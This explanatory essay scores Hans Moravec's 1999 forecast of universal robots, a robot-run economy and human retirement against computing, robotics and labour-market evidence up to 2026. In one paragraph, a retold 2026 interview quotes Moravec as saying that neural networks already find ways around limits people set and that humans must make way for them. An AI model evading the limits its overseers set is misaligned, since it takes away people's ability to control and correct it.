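# Hans Moravec's 1999 forecast of a robot-run economy and human retirement, scored to 2026

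## What Moravec predicted, and by when

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, he worked on the Stanford Cart, a remote-controlled robot the size of a card table with a television camera on top. His programs let it map an obstacle course and drive through it at about ten metres an hour. In 1980 he helped found Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, according to the biography attached to his late-2000 talk *Robots*.

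Moravec's first book, *Mind Children* (1988), argued that machines would overtake human minds. *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (Oxford University Press, 1999) updated and expanded the argument. In his online synopsis of *Robot*, he says that robots will match human intelligence in less than fifty years, and he suggests how people could live comfortably in a fully automated economy. He envisions mass-produced "universal robots" that can run programs for almost any physical chore, as a computer can for almost any data task. They would come in four generations, which he likens to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. After that, companies would run without human workers or managers, and everyone would draw a pension for life.

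The schedule assumes that a computer as powerful as an animal's brain can, with the right programs, do what the animal does. Moravec estimated the computing power of each animal's brain by scaling up from the retina, and projected the dates from the growth of computing. He said he would be proved wrong if robots had enough computing power to match the whole brain but still could not perform some animal or human skill, because that would mean brains have something that computers lack.

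### The dated claims

Moravec's dates are spread across several texts. The nearest ones are in the book's preface, signed in May 1998 and put online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*. His December 1999 article for *Scientific American*, *Rise of the Robots*, restates the schedule and gives each generation of robots a computing speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The dates for the economy come from three reviews of the book: *Robots* (1999), an unsigned notice in the futurology magazine *The Futurist*; Charles Platt's *Redundancy Has Its Virtues* (1998), in *Wired*; and Christopher Dewdney's *We, robots?* (1999), in the Toronto *Globe and Mail*.

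| Claim | Date | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Factory vehicles work in unmapped areas | About 2000 | Stated: Moravec's preface |
| Small home vacuum robots reach a mass market | 2005 | Stated: Moravec's preface |
| First universal robots, lizardlike, 5,000 MIPS | 2010 | Stated: Moravec's preface and his 1999 article |
| Second generation, mouselike, 100,000 MIPS | 2020 | Follows from "a decade each" |
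| Third generation, monkeylike, 5 million MIPS | 2030 | Follows from "a decade each"; Platt also gives about 2030 |
| Fourth generation, humanlike, 100 million MIPS | 2040 | Stated: Moravec's 1999 article |
| Robots surpass human intelligence | Well before 2050 | Stated: Moravec's 1999 article |
| Human retirement | As early as 2050 | Reported by The Futurist |
| End of capitalism | Within a century, so by about 2099 | Reported by Dewdney |

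Only the dates for the second and third generations are inferred. Moravec wrote that each generation would span a decade, so with the first in 2010 and the fourth in 2040, the second falls in 2020 and the third in 2030. The 2030 date has some independent support, because Platt places the "crucial transition" around then, when robots start to act on internal rumination instead of trial and error, which is the step from the second generation to the third. The 2020 date has no similar support. For retirement, "as early as 2050" gives only an earliest date, so the forecast would not strictly be refuted if people were still working in 2051.

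Moravec's near-term predictions were specific enough to score. He planned to sell a basketball-sized "navigation head", fitted with cameras, that would bolt onto existing forklifts, floor scrubbers and transport carts. Staff would teach a vehicle a new route by leading it through once, without calling in a specialist, and it would then have to work for at least six months without a debilitating mistake. He had noticed that customers sent back robots that ran perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs.

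Moravec (1998) also specified a home vacuum, the "Dustbot", in *Universal Robots*, a preview of the book's fourth chapter. The robot would have a 1,000-MIPS computer and small cameras on all four sides. It would memorise a new home in three dimensions, recharge and empty its own dust at a dock, and perhaps ask how often to clean each room. He hoped it would sell for about $1,000.

Each of these dates depends on the one before it, so an early delay would push back the rest. Income from factory vehicles would pay for the vacuum cleaners, vacuum cleaners would open a mass market, and competition in that market would produce cleaning robots with arms and eventually the universal robot. The computing forecast left more room for delay. Going from 5,000 to 100 million MIPS in thirty years requires computer power to double roughly every two years, and Moravec reported that computer power for a given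 price had doubled every year in the 1990s.

### What each generation would do

A first-generation robot would be about the size of a person and able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. It would cope only with situations its programmers had foreseen. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), an essay containing an earlier version of the book's argument, gives the example of a robot that gets stuck in a kitchen because part of the workspace is awkwardly small. The robot can't work out a solution itself, so the owner has to abandon the task, rearrange the kitchen or find altered software.

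A second-generation robot in the same cramped kitchen would make several false starts, probably find a method of its own, and keep getting better at it. In Moravec's design, conditioning programs send a positive signal when the robot finishes a job fast or keeps its batteries charged, and a negative one when it hits or breaks something. The robot then favours whatever earned the positive signals.

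Robots that learn this way make every mistake in somebody's house, so Moravec expected third-generation robots to rehearse first in an onboard simulation of objects, people and themselves. They would usually get a new task right the first time, and they could also learn by watching. If someone asked why there were candles on the table, such a robot might consult its simulation and reply that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner.

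The fourth generation adds reasoning to the simulation, so that a robot can abstract, generalise and turn a broad instruction into a detailed plan. In an example from the 1993 essay, someone tells a robot that the water is running in the bathtub. The robot cannot see the tub, but it works out that the tub will overflow and goes to turn off the tap. At its most advanced, this ability would let a robot act on the instruction "earn a living". Moravec was sure that these robots would outperform people in all physical and intellectual work.

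### From jobs to retirement

The 1993 essay also divides the economic story into periods. In the short run (the early 2000s), cheap and capable robots displace workers faster than shorter hours can spread the remaining work. In the medium run (around 2050), people live on pensions funded by taxes on robot companies. In the long run (2100 and beyond), superintelligent machines, and people who have given up their legal status as humans, spread into space and leave Earth to everyone else.

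The book keeps this order but goes further on ownership. In the essay, human shareholders keep collecting dividends even under total automation, until the majority votes to change the system. By 1999 Moravec expected entire corporations with no human employees or investors. According to Dewdney, he reasoned that a company that spends resources on paying its owners will lose to one that does not. The "end of capitalism" in the table therefore means that private owners disappear while markets and competition continue.

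One economic claim has no specific date, so it cannot be scored against a deadline. According to the publisher's description of the 2002 paperback of *Robot*, robots will first cause "massive, unprecedented unemployment" in the "not-too-distant future", and the comfortable period will follow. Evidence on jobs can still help show whether this sequence has begun.

### How the dates moved

Moravec had been making forecasts like these for more than twenty years when the book came out, and he was open about how they had changed, in the preface and in a short note, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he estimated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire a million microprocessors together and reach the brain's computing power in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. The science fiction magazine *Analog* published a version of this forecast in 1978. Nobody funded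 the project, and he then proposed a multimillion-dollar supercomputer in twenty years and, in *Mind Children*, a $10,000 personal computer in forty years, or about 2028.

Between 1978 and 1988, Moravec's forecast for human-level machines moved from ten years away to forty. Some of that increase is a real retreat, but some comes from a change in target, since a human-level machine is much harder to build for $10,000 than for a billion dollars.

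After 1988 the later dates in the schedule moved much less. The 1993 essay puts the arrival of the fourth generation between 2030 and 2040. The preface projects humanlike competence in $1,000 computers in forty years, or about 2038. In the 2004 note Moravec expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain's computing power by about 2030, though this forecast covers only hardware. By then he had raised his estimate of the brain's power tenfold, to 100 trillion operations per second, but the cost of computing had fallen faster, which offset the increase.

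Moravec kept pushing back his near-term dates. In *Mind Children* he had hoped for robots that roam freely and help around the house, and in the preface he concedes that there still were none, before adding "But, this time for sure!" The 1993 essay put the first universal robots between 2000 and 2010, and the preface put them at 2010. The slides for his talk in late 2000 put them at 2020, with robots comparable to larger mammals at 2030. The abstract of the same talk gives only "sometime after 2010". For home vacuums, the abstract gives 2005 and the slides give 2010. He had promised factory vehicles by about 2000 in the preface, but at the time of the talk they were still up to three years away.

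If the slides reflect what Moravec really thought, he had postponed his date for the first universal robots from 2010 to 2020 within about two years of publishing the book. In the talk, he still forecast that every human task could be automated by mid-century. It is fair to judge the book by its own date of 2010, but a universal robot that arrived in the early 2020s, though very late by that standard, would have nearly met the date in the talk.

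His hardware requirement for a first-generation robot rose as well, from 1,000 MIPS in 1993 to 5,000 in 1999 and tens of thousands in the talk. The 1993 essay gives 30,000, 1 million and 3 million MIPS for the later generations. The last figure is probably a misprint for 30 million, since the other steps are about thirtyfold and he rates the whole brain at 10 million MIPS in the same essay.

### Moravec's own doubts, then and now

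Moravec did not claim much precision. In the preface he calls his time scale "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". He reasons that each stage of evolution took less time than the one before, while his schedule gives every stage equal time. Our ancestors took 300 million years to get from tiny creatures of insect-like complexity to something like a lizard, another 150 million to reach the mouse stage, 70 million more to the monkey and only 50 million to the human.

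The correction would divide the years from 1998 to 2040 in evolution's proportions, putting the lizardlike robot at about 2020, the mouselike one at 2031, the monkeylike one at 2036 and the humanlike one still at 2040. This is an illustration, not a forecast Moravec made, but its first two dates are very close to those in his slides. The caveat makes his long-run forecast hard to refute before about 2040, because it allows for both a late first generation and sudden progress near the end.

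He expected to publish a corrected projection in a later book, "dated, say, 2008!", but no such book appeared. A few years after *Robot*, tired of trying to persuade people, he stopped publishing and lecturing and concentrated on Seegrid, the industrial robot company he had founded. By Gwern's count in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), Moravec had been publicly silent for almost two decades when a journalist interviewed him in April 2026. The Chinese news site Huxiu retold that interview in *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026).

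In that account Moravec, now 77 and retired, says of AI in general that things are broadly on track and will not take long. He does not defend the 2010 date for universal robots or offer a new one. He says his household's current robot vacuum, a Roborock, is the first to live up to what he hoped for in the 1980s. The family had owned several before it, so by his own standard a satisfactory vacuum came well after 2005.

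He also admits to one large mistake. He had expected engineers to build advanced AI by designing and programming a separate module for each ability. He did not take neural networks seriously, although Geoffrey Hinton was developing them along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon, and ChatGPT surprised him. In the 1993 essay, robot companies go on serving people because humans have written the law into the companies' motives. Huxiu reports that Moravec no longer expects that kind of control to work, because networks develop their abilities from data and already find ways around the limits people set. He thinks humans will have to make way for them regardless. This removes one of the main safeguards from his retirement plan, and he suggests no replacement.

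### The four verdicts

Each dated claim gets one of four verdicts, as of December 2026:

- Met on time: machines or arrangements that fit Moravec's description were in ordinary use by the end of the year he named. Where he wrote "about", one extra year is allowable.
- Met late: they came after that, but before the end of 2026.
- Not met by its date: the date has passed and nothing in ordinary use fits the description.
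- Not yet due: the date is still ahead.

Moravec was forecasting products that people would buy and rely on, so a prototype or a staged demonstration does not meet the forecast. Computing power alone does not meet it either. A robot with a 100,000-MIPS processor is still a first-generation robot if it keeps repeating the same error.

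## Computing power and robots in use

Moravec's schedule starts from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he had spent years programming computers to do part of its job. The retina detects edges and movement. In his 1999 article Moravec counted about a million small image regions, each making about 10 detections a second, and he knew that an efficient vision program needs at least 100 instructions for one detection. A computer doing the retina's work therefore has to run:

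1,000,000 regions × 10 detections × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The circuitry that does this weighs about 0.02 grams. A human brain weighs about 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much, which gives 75 million MIPS. Moravec rounded this up to 100 million. A year earlier, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he had compared volumes instead, put the ratio at about 100,000 and got 100 million directly.

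He also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would reconcile the two figures. But the match adds little support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that efficiency and a different fraction would have sounded just as plausible.

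In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Robin Hanson et al., 1998), the neuroscience researcher Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina could be used to estimate the computing power of the whole brain. The retina is flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may pack in more computing. Sandberg's rough count, based on signals passing between groups of cortical neurons, came to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that an estimate based on the retina could be too high or too low, since evolution may have made the retina unusually compact or may have found better designs where tissue did not need to be transparent. Even a hundredfold error would shift the forecast by only seven to thirteen years if computing power doubles every one or two years.

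### What $1,000 buys

In a 2004 note, Moravec predicted that a $1,000 machine would have this much computing power by about 2030. Whether the industry is on course depends heavily on what counts as an instruction. He meant a very basic task, like adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory.

Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $999, is a good test case. Its core count and clock speed come from Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5080*, and most of the speeds below come from HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Full Specs*. The figure in the first row is 10,752 cores multiplied by 2.62 billion cycles a second. The figure in the second row is twice as large because one instruction can combine a multiplication and an addition.

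| What counts | Trillions per second | Compared with Moravec's 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit instructions | 28 | 28% |
| 32-bit arithmetic operations | 56 | 56% |
| 8-bit operations | 450 | 4.5 times |
| 4-bit operations, skipping zeros | 1,801 | 18 times |

Moravec's definition fits the first two rows best, because a ten-digit number needs slightly more than 32 bits and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. By those rows, the card falls short by a factor of two to four.

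A more generous conversion, by Grace (2015) for the research project AI Impacts, uses an observed relationship between the two speed ratings to equate 100 million MIPS with about 30 trillion floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractions) a second. The RTX 5080 easily exceeds that. The smaller RTX 5070, which launched at $549, also reaches it, at 30.84 trillion, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Review*.

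The stricter count better matches what Moravec was measuring. He took his MIPS ratings from benchmark programs, whereas a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when thousands of cores do similar calculations at once. He had this problem in 1992, when he tried to run his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine, a supercomputer with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, as he told Hanson. His desktop workstation gave 20 MIPS. Neural networks, however, consist mostly of calculations that suit a graphics card, so the advertised speed is less misleading for AI than for other programs.

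Memory is much further behind. Moravec estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses store about a byte each, or 100 million megabytes in all, and thought a computer interacting with people should have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, less than 1/6,000 of the brain's total. Disks are cheap enough to provide far more storage, but they're also far slower, and his ratio concerns how quickly a machine can go through its entire memory.

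Rising prices have recently worked against Moravec's forecast too. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080* lists the card at $1,666 in August 2026, and Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026) reports that it cost $2,000 by late October. Graphics card prices in general rose 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so a reasonable test of the forecast allows about $2,000 in today's money. In 2025 that bought an RTX 5090 at its launch price, which performs 104.8 trillion 32-bit operations a second, just over his target. The same amount now buys a card about half as fast.

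Moravec's hardware forecast runs to the end of 2030, so it cannot be scored yet. Measured in 32-bit operations, and with his $1,000 price taken literally, computing power per dollar must grow by a factor of about 3.6 by then, doubling a little faster than every two and a half years. That is slower than any rate he recorded for the last five decades of the twentieth century, but it requires the current price rises to stop. His memory forecast will almost certainly fail.

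Computers built for robots are slower than a desktop graphics card because they have to run on a battery. NVIDIA advertises 2,070 trillion operations a second for its *Jetson Thor Developer Kit*. These are 4-bit operations with the zeros skipped, so the figure can't be compared directly with Moravec's estimate for the human brain, which is about a twentieth as large. Even at the graphics card's clock speed, the chip's 2,560 cores would run fewer than 7 trillion instructions a second, or 7 million MIPS, a little above the 5 million Moravec wanted for his monkeylike third generation. The kit cost $3,499 at launch, according to NVIDIA, and $5,499 a year later.

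### Does computing power set the date?

Cheap hardware produces robots on schedule only if software keeps up, an assumption people have argued about for decades. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), using an invented dialogue in which the Moravec of 1988 predicts human-level AI for about 2010, when supercomputers were due to reach 10 trillion operations a second. Yudkowsky grants that the supercomputer forecast was nearly perfect, since the real date was 2008. But he argues that the arrival of AI also depends on how much researchers know about building minds and how much computing a mind needs given that knowledge, and neither can be read from a graph of computer prices.

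Several readers objected that Moravec had never predicted 2010. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano traced the date to a sentence in *Mind Children* that gives 2010 for a powerful enough $10 million supercomputer and 2030 for a $1,000 personal computer. Gwern read Moravec as saying that the research can really start only once the hardware is available.

They are right about the date. But under Gwern's defence, the programs may come any number of years after the hardware, so knowing when the hardware arrives doesn't tell you when to expect the robots.

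Carl Shulman, another commenter, gave a better defense of the method. He argued that computing power deserves the most weight because it has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. Christiano described a chess comparison that gives some idea of how much hardware and algorithms each contributed. Modern algorithms could match the program that won the 1995 world computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware cuts the cost of matching it by a factor of far more than 1,000. But no practical amount of computing would bring the 1995 program up to modern strength, so further progress also required new ideas.

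In *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie, who evaluates AI models, recalls spending months at Oxford designing clever computer vision systems, only for a simple one with far more computing power to beat them in early 2021. He traces the lesson to a 1976 essay in which Moravec wrote that "with enough power, anything will fly", and he thinks people who bet against Moravec have tended to miss the big trends. The lesson is hard to dispute for vision and language. However, Albanie's examples are all software, so they don't show whether more computing power helps as much with robots that must handle physical objects.

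Moravec expected robots earlier than they came, whereas a more recent forecast of human-level AI now looks too late. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing such AI would need, partly from the brain, and got a date around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to one input. Cotra expected better algorithms to make computing about 30% more effective each year, and the real figure was nearer 200%. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that an estimate with one badly wrong input is worth little, however careful the others are. Moravec's forecast is also vulnerable to a single wrong input.

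In 1998, Hanson asked whose computers determine the pace of AI progress. If it depends on the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a toy model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers have enough computing power by year 14, and could reach it then if so few people could make all the necessary discoveries, which Moravec doubted. He also conceded that if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computing power, other bottlenecks would limit progress.

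AI companies now have both large staffs and enormous computers. Moravec had thought this unlikely, asking why anyone would use a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. He expected people to wait until such a machine cost $1,000. Grace found that threshold puzzling, because a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that. Buyers should therefore be willing to pay about $1 million, which would bring the date forward by about a decade. Moravec answered his own question in the same paper by pointing out that a big computer at the factory could do the learning once and copy the result into any number of robots, but he did not revise his $1,000 price.

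### Carts, vacuum cleaners and the missing universal robot

In 1999 Moravec counted 10,000 commercial mobile robots at work worldwide, and the smartest ran at about 10 MIPS. Most followed wires under the floor, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install. Others steered by walls, doorways and bar codes, but a specialist had to program every route, and most buyers lost interest. He saw a bigger market in the 100,000 floor cleaners and perhaps a million forklifts that businesses already used.

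In February 2003 Moravec and Scott Friedman founded Seegrid in Pittsburgh. Their first planned product was a self-driving cart instead of the bolt-on head Moravec had described in the book. A worker would push the cart through the building once, stopping to name the important places on a menu, and after that the cart would drive itself to any of them. Moravec reported that by 2004 Seegrid was building vehicles that steered by camera, with onboard computers running about a billion operations a second, or 1,000 MIPS, the speed he had said this kind of navigation would need.

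Seegrid went on to sell self-driving trucks to factories and warehouses, and vehicles that navigate without wires or markers are now ordinary industrial equipment. Moravec had predicted them for about 2000, before his company existed, so his forecast was met late. His estimate of the computing power was more accurate than his date.

Home robot vacuums arrived before the factory vehicles that Moravec expected to fund them. iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 at about $200, a fifth of the price he hoped for, and it found a mass market by 2005, so that claim was met on time. However, the early Roomba was much simpler than his Dustbot. It had no map of the house and covered the floor by bouncing off things. Vacuums that map a home and empty themselves at a dock came years later, so his forecast of the Dustbot itself was met late.

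The next step in Moravec's plan, from vacuums to cleaning robots with arms, has gone less well. More than two decades of sales have mostly led to better vacuums. The Roomba succeeded because it needed very little intelligence, which may be why it contributed so little to the development of a universal robot.

No machine in ordinary use in 2010 could do the range of chores Moravec had listed, and none can now, so his first-generation claim was not met by its date. His second-generation claim, for 2020, was not met by its date either, because a robot must be able to do general chores before it can improve at them with practice. Moravec's revised date for the first generation, also 2020, has passed without such a robot. By 2003 he had moved the fourth generation to about fifty years away.

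### Moravec's own test

Moravec's test was whether robots with as much computing power as a brain would still lack any skill. On the strict count, robots do not yet carry the computing power of a human brain, but they can easily carry that of a lizard or mouse brain. A Jetson Thor running at 7 million MIPS would have over a thousand times the power Moravec specified for the first generation of robots and about seventy times what he specified for the second.

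The delay already counts against Moravec's schedule, which assumed that computing power would determine how fast robots improved. It is weaker evidence against his deeper claim that brains do nothing a computer can't, because robots are getting better at the missing skills and the delay has more ordinary explanations.

One problem is a shortage of training data. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable record of what hands do and feel. Moravec partly anticipated this. He told Hanson that ordinary computers can rely on people to get data from the physical world, whereas for robots "the hard parts are front and center". But his plan did not have robots collecting experience on a large scale until the third generation, and this now looks necessary for the first.

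Explaining the delay by the limits of robot hands is more awkward for Moravec, because he wrote that arms and other moving parts adequate for manual work already existed, and cited industrial robots as proof. An industrial arm's ability to repeat one movement on identical parts is weak evidence that it could sort laundry. If hand hardware is holding robots back, no forecast based on computing power could have given the right date.

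Moravec's standard for reliability was six months without a debilitating mistake. A robot that handles one part a minute in eight-hour shifts would process about 60,000 parts in that time. With a 95% success rate, it would fail about 24 times a shift. Many of those failures would be harmless, such as dropping a part it can pick up again, but if even one in a hundred needed a person to step in, the robot would need help about once a week.

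The price of computing supports Moravec's forecast more than it hurts it. A robot maker in 2026 can buy enough computing for a capable machine, but not yet at the price of a household appliance. Moravec thought home robots would have to sell for about $1,000. The Jetson Thor kit alone costs more than five times that, and even the bare module launched at $2,999 each for buyers ordering a thousand from Nvidia.

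Lack of data and poor reliability seem the strongest of these explanations, since they would hold back even a robot with perfect hands and free computing power. Neither requires the brain to have some special ingredient, so Moravec's assumption has passed his test so far. But he set no time limit for the engineering, which makes the test very hard to fail.

### Reasoning came first

Moravec expected physical skill to be harder for machines than reasoning. His 1998 paper, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Compute Theory of Everything*, describes human abilities as a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the flood to reach the peaks in another half century, around 2048. The foothills have indeed flooded first. Albanie cites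 measurements by the evaluation group METR of the longest software tasks that the best AI model could complete in half of its attempts. In early 2024 these were tasks that took a skilled person about five minutes, and by late 2025 they were tasks that took almost five hours.

In Moravec's plan for robots, however, reasoning comes last, in the fourth generation. He expected the reasoning programs to descend from theorem provers and expert systems (programs that apply rules written by specialists), so he foresaw that reasoning would develop separately. But he did not expect it to be ready while robots still struggled with first-generation chores.

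Moravec was also wrong about where machine intelligence would come from. He told Hanson that early AI researchers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce conscious human thought without the perception and movement that underlie it. He wanted to build intelligence from the bottom up, as evolution had. In his reply to Sandberg, he said more specialised designs looked much superior to neural networks for controlling robots. Neural networks trained largely on human writing have since learned to reason without a body, and engineers are now connecting them to robots.

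Moravec's forecasts for 2030 and 2040 are not yet due, and they are harder to judge because reasoning has advanced ahead of physical skill. A robot in 2026 can already work out that a running bath will overflow, which Moravec expected only from the fourth generation, but it may still fail to turn off the tap. If physical skill catches up, the remaining generations could arrive almost together instead of a decade apart.

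## Labour statistics and studies of displacement

In a 1993 essay, Moravec explained why he thought employment would not recover from robots as it had from earlier automation. The industrial revolution ruined millions of home workers, who then competed for too few factory jobs. Over the following generations working hours fell by half, so factories needed more people and wages rose. But if robots can do almost everything, sharing out the remaining work would shrink the average workday to practically zero.

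People could still move into services for one another, and Moravec thought many already had. His examples included government bureaucracy, cosmetic medicine, mass entertainment and "speculative writing". But a hairdresser has to buy food and clothes with money from customers, some of whom earn their wages on farms and in factories. After robots take those jobs, the hairdresser still pays the farms and factories, but the robots don't buy haircuts. Money accumulates in the automated industries, and in what Moravec calls the "ridiculous extreme" the robots fill warehouses with essentials that nobody can afford.

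Moravec saw that this was incomplete, because factories have owners who can spend their dividends on services such as haircuts. Service workers would then depend on a small class of rich customers, as tradespeople once depended on the gentry, and he expected these workers to vote for a pension instead. So his argument is about who owns the robots, since the money would still exist but most people would lose their claim to it.

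Wages might also hold up better than Moravec assumed. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2017) models an economy that invests in both robots and ordinary capital, such as buildings and conventional machines. Robots make ordinary capital more profitable, so firms buy more of it, which eventually raises demand for human workers. Wages fall at first and then recover, although in many versions of the model the low-wage phase lasts from 20 to more than 50 years. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, wages never recover and the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) falls towards zero. Moravec's fourth generation of robots, which he expected to have the general competence of human beings, would be close to perfect substitutes.

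### Robots at the bottom of the triangle

In the book, Moravec pictures the world's jobs as a triangle, with low-skilled, low-paid work at the broad base, white-collar work in the narrower middle and elite work at the tip. Robots take the jobs at the bottom first and push people up into jobs that need more training, until the last human workers leave the workforce from the top.

Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, a review of the book for *SIAM News*, objected that computers and machine tools were already taking over the work of middle managers and skilled production workers, contrary to Moravec's account. That left people with jobs too complex for a machine and jobs not worth building a machine to do. As machines improved, he expected people to leave the workforce from both the top and the bottom of the job hierarchy.

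Case was right about the decades before and after his review. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the labour economist David Autor calculated that four groups of middle-skill occupations (sales, office work, production and machine operation) fell from 60% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Employment grew in higher-skill professional work and lower-skill personal services. Cleaners' jobs were safer than bookkeepers' because cleaning requires skills that robots still lack.

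### The totals since 1999

If robots had started to displace people on the scale Moravec described, national statistics would show it. The November 2026 figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and the world figures are International Labour Organization estimates. The workweek figures cover production and nonsupervisory staff because the Bureau's series for all employees doesn't go back to 1999.

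| Measure | 1999 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment | 4.2% | 4.0% (November 2026) |
| Share of US population aged 16 and over with a job | 64.3% | 59.3% (November 2026) |
| US private-sector workweek | 34.3 hours | 33.8 hours (November 2026) |
| US manufacturing jobs | 17.3 million | Under 13 million (2026) |
| US labour share, businesses outside farming | A little over 60% | About 54% (late 2025) |
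| World unemployment | About 6% | 4.9% (2026 projection) |
| Share of world population aged 15 and over with a job | About 61% | About 58% (mid-2020s) |

Moravec's publisher promised unprecedented unemployment, which in the US would mean a rate above the roughly 25% of 1933. In the year to November 2026, the rate fell from 4.5% to 4.0%, even though the share of people with a job also fell, from 59.6% to 59.3%. Only people looking for work count as unemployed, and more people were neither working nor looking. The Bureau counted only 328,000 people who weren't looking because they believed there was no work for them.

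The employment share accounts for people who stop looking for work, but it also falls when a population ages or studies for longer. Among Americans aged 25 to 54, who are mostly too old for college and too young to retire, it was 81.5% in 1999 and stayed between 80% and 81% throughout 2025. Automation could therefore explain a fall of at most a point or so.

The average American workweek has fallen by only half an hour in the 27 years since Moravec's forecast. At that rate, it would reach zero in about 1,800 years. Only 4.5 million Americans in November 2026 were working part time because their employer had cut their hours or they couldn't find a full-time job, so the average probably doesn't hide a large split between people who work long hours and people who can't get enough.

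Manufacturing looks closer to Moravec's forecast because it has lost about a quarter of its jobs, but most of those losses came between 2000 and 2010, during a surge in Chinese imports and the deep recession that followed. Manufacturing employment then recovered slightly, and it rose by 117,000 between December 2025 and November 2026.

The falling labour share is the best aggregate evidence for Moravec's forecast, because it can reveal income shifting from workers to owners even when everyone still has a job. But the share began falling long before modern AI. Economists also blame trade, the growing power of large firms and changes in how statisticians measure income, and the share alone can't separate these causes from automation.

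People have moved into services much as Moravec expected. Health care alone added an average of 30,000 jobs a month in the year to October 2026, nearly half of all US job growth. Much of the money for those jobs comes from taxes and insurance, so the service economy doesn't depend entirely on factory workers' spending. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, wants to expand this funding by using revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. This would return money to service workers as wages, a possibility Moravec's argument leaves out.

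### Industrial robots

National labour statistics reflect many things besides robots, so economists compare places that got many robots with places that got few. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did this in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) for 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure from its existing industries and how fast those industries were adopting robots. To separate the effects of robots from those of other problems in the American economy, they used robot adoption in European countries to isolate the part of adoption that came from better technology.

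"Robots and Jobs" (2020), a study of US labour markets from 1990 to 2007, estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers over that period, which implies a national loss of around 400,000 jobs. The losses hurt places like Detroit but were a small fraction of a workforce of well over 100 million.

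Germany had far more robots per worker, but *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, 2021) found no effect on total local employment there between 1994 and 2014, because growth in business services made up for lost manufacturing jobs. Factory workers mostly stayed with their employers and changed tasks. The lost jobs were ones young people would otherwise have taken. Even so, the labour share fell in the areas with the most robots.

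Later work has made the American estimate look less typical. Dario Guarascio and colleagues (2024) combined 33 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average effect on employment close to zero once they corrected for journals' preference for negative estimates. These findings suggest that single-purpose robots, even in large numbers, don't start the move to total automation that Moravec predicted. They don't refute his argument, because a universal robot, unlike a welding arm, could also do a displaced welder's next job.

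### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers looking for effects of AI usually rank occupations by "exposure", the share of their tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. They then check whether the more exposed occupations have done worse since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used unusually good data, monthly records of individual workers from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so a company that cut all jobs equally would not count as evidence. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment among experienced workers in the same occupations had not fallen.

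The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19%. Most of it comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. The declines are concentrated where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and employment is flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers.

The paper attributes the gap to generative AI only cautiously, because the gap shrinks after controlling for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The paper also finds no economy-wide displacement. But several alternative explanations, including higher interest rates and remote work, do not account for the gap.

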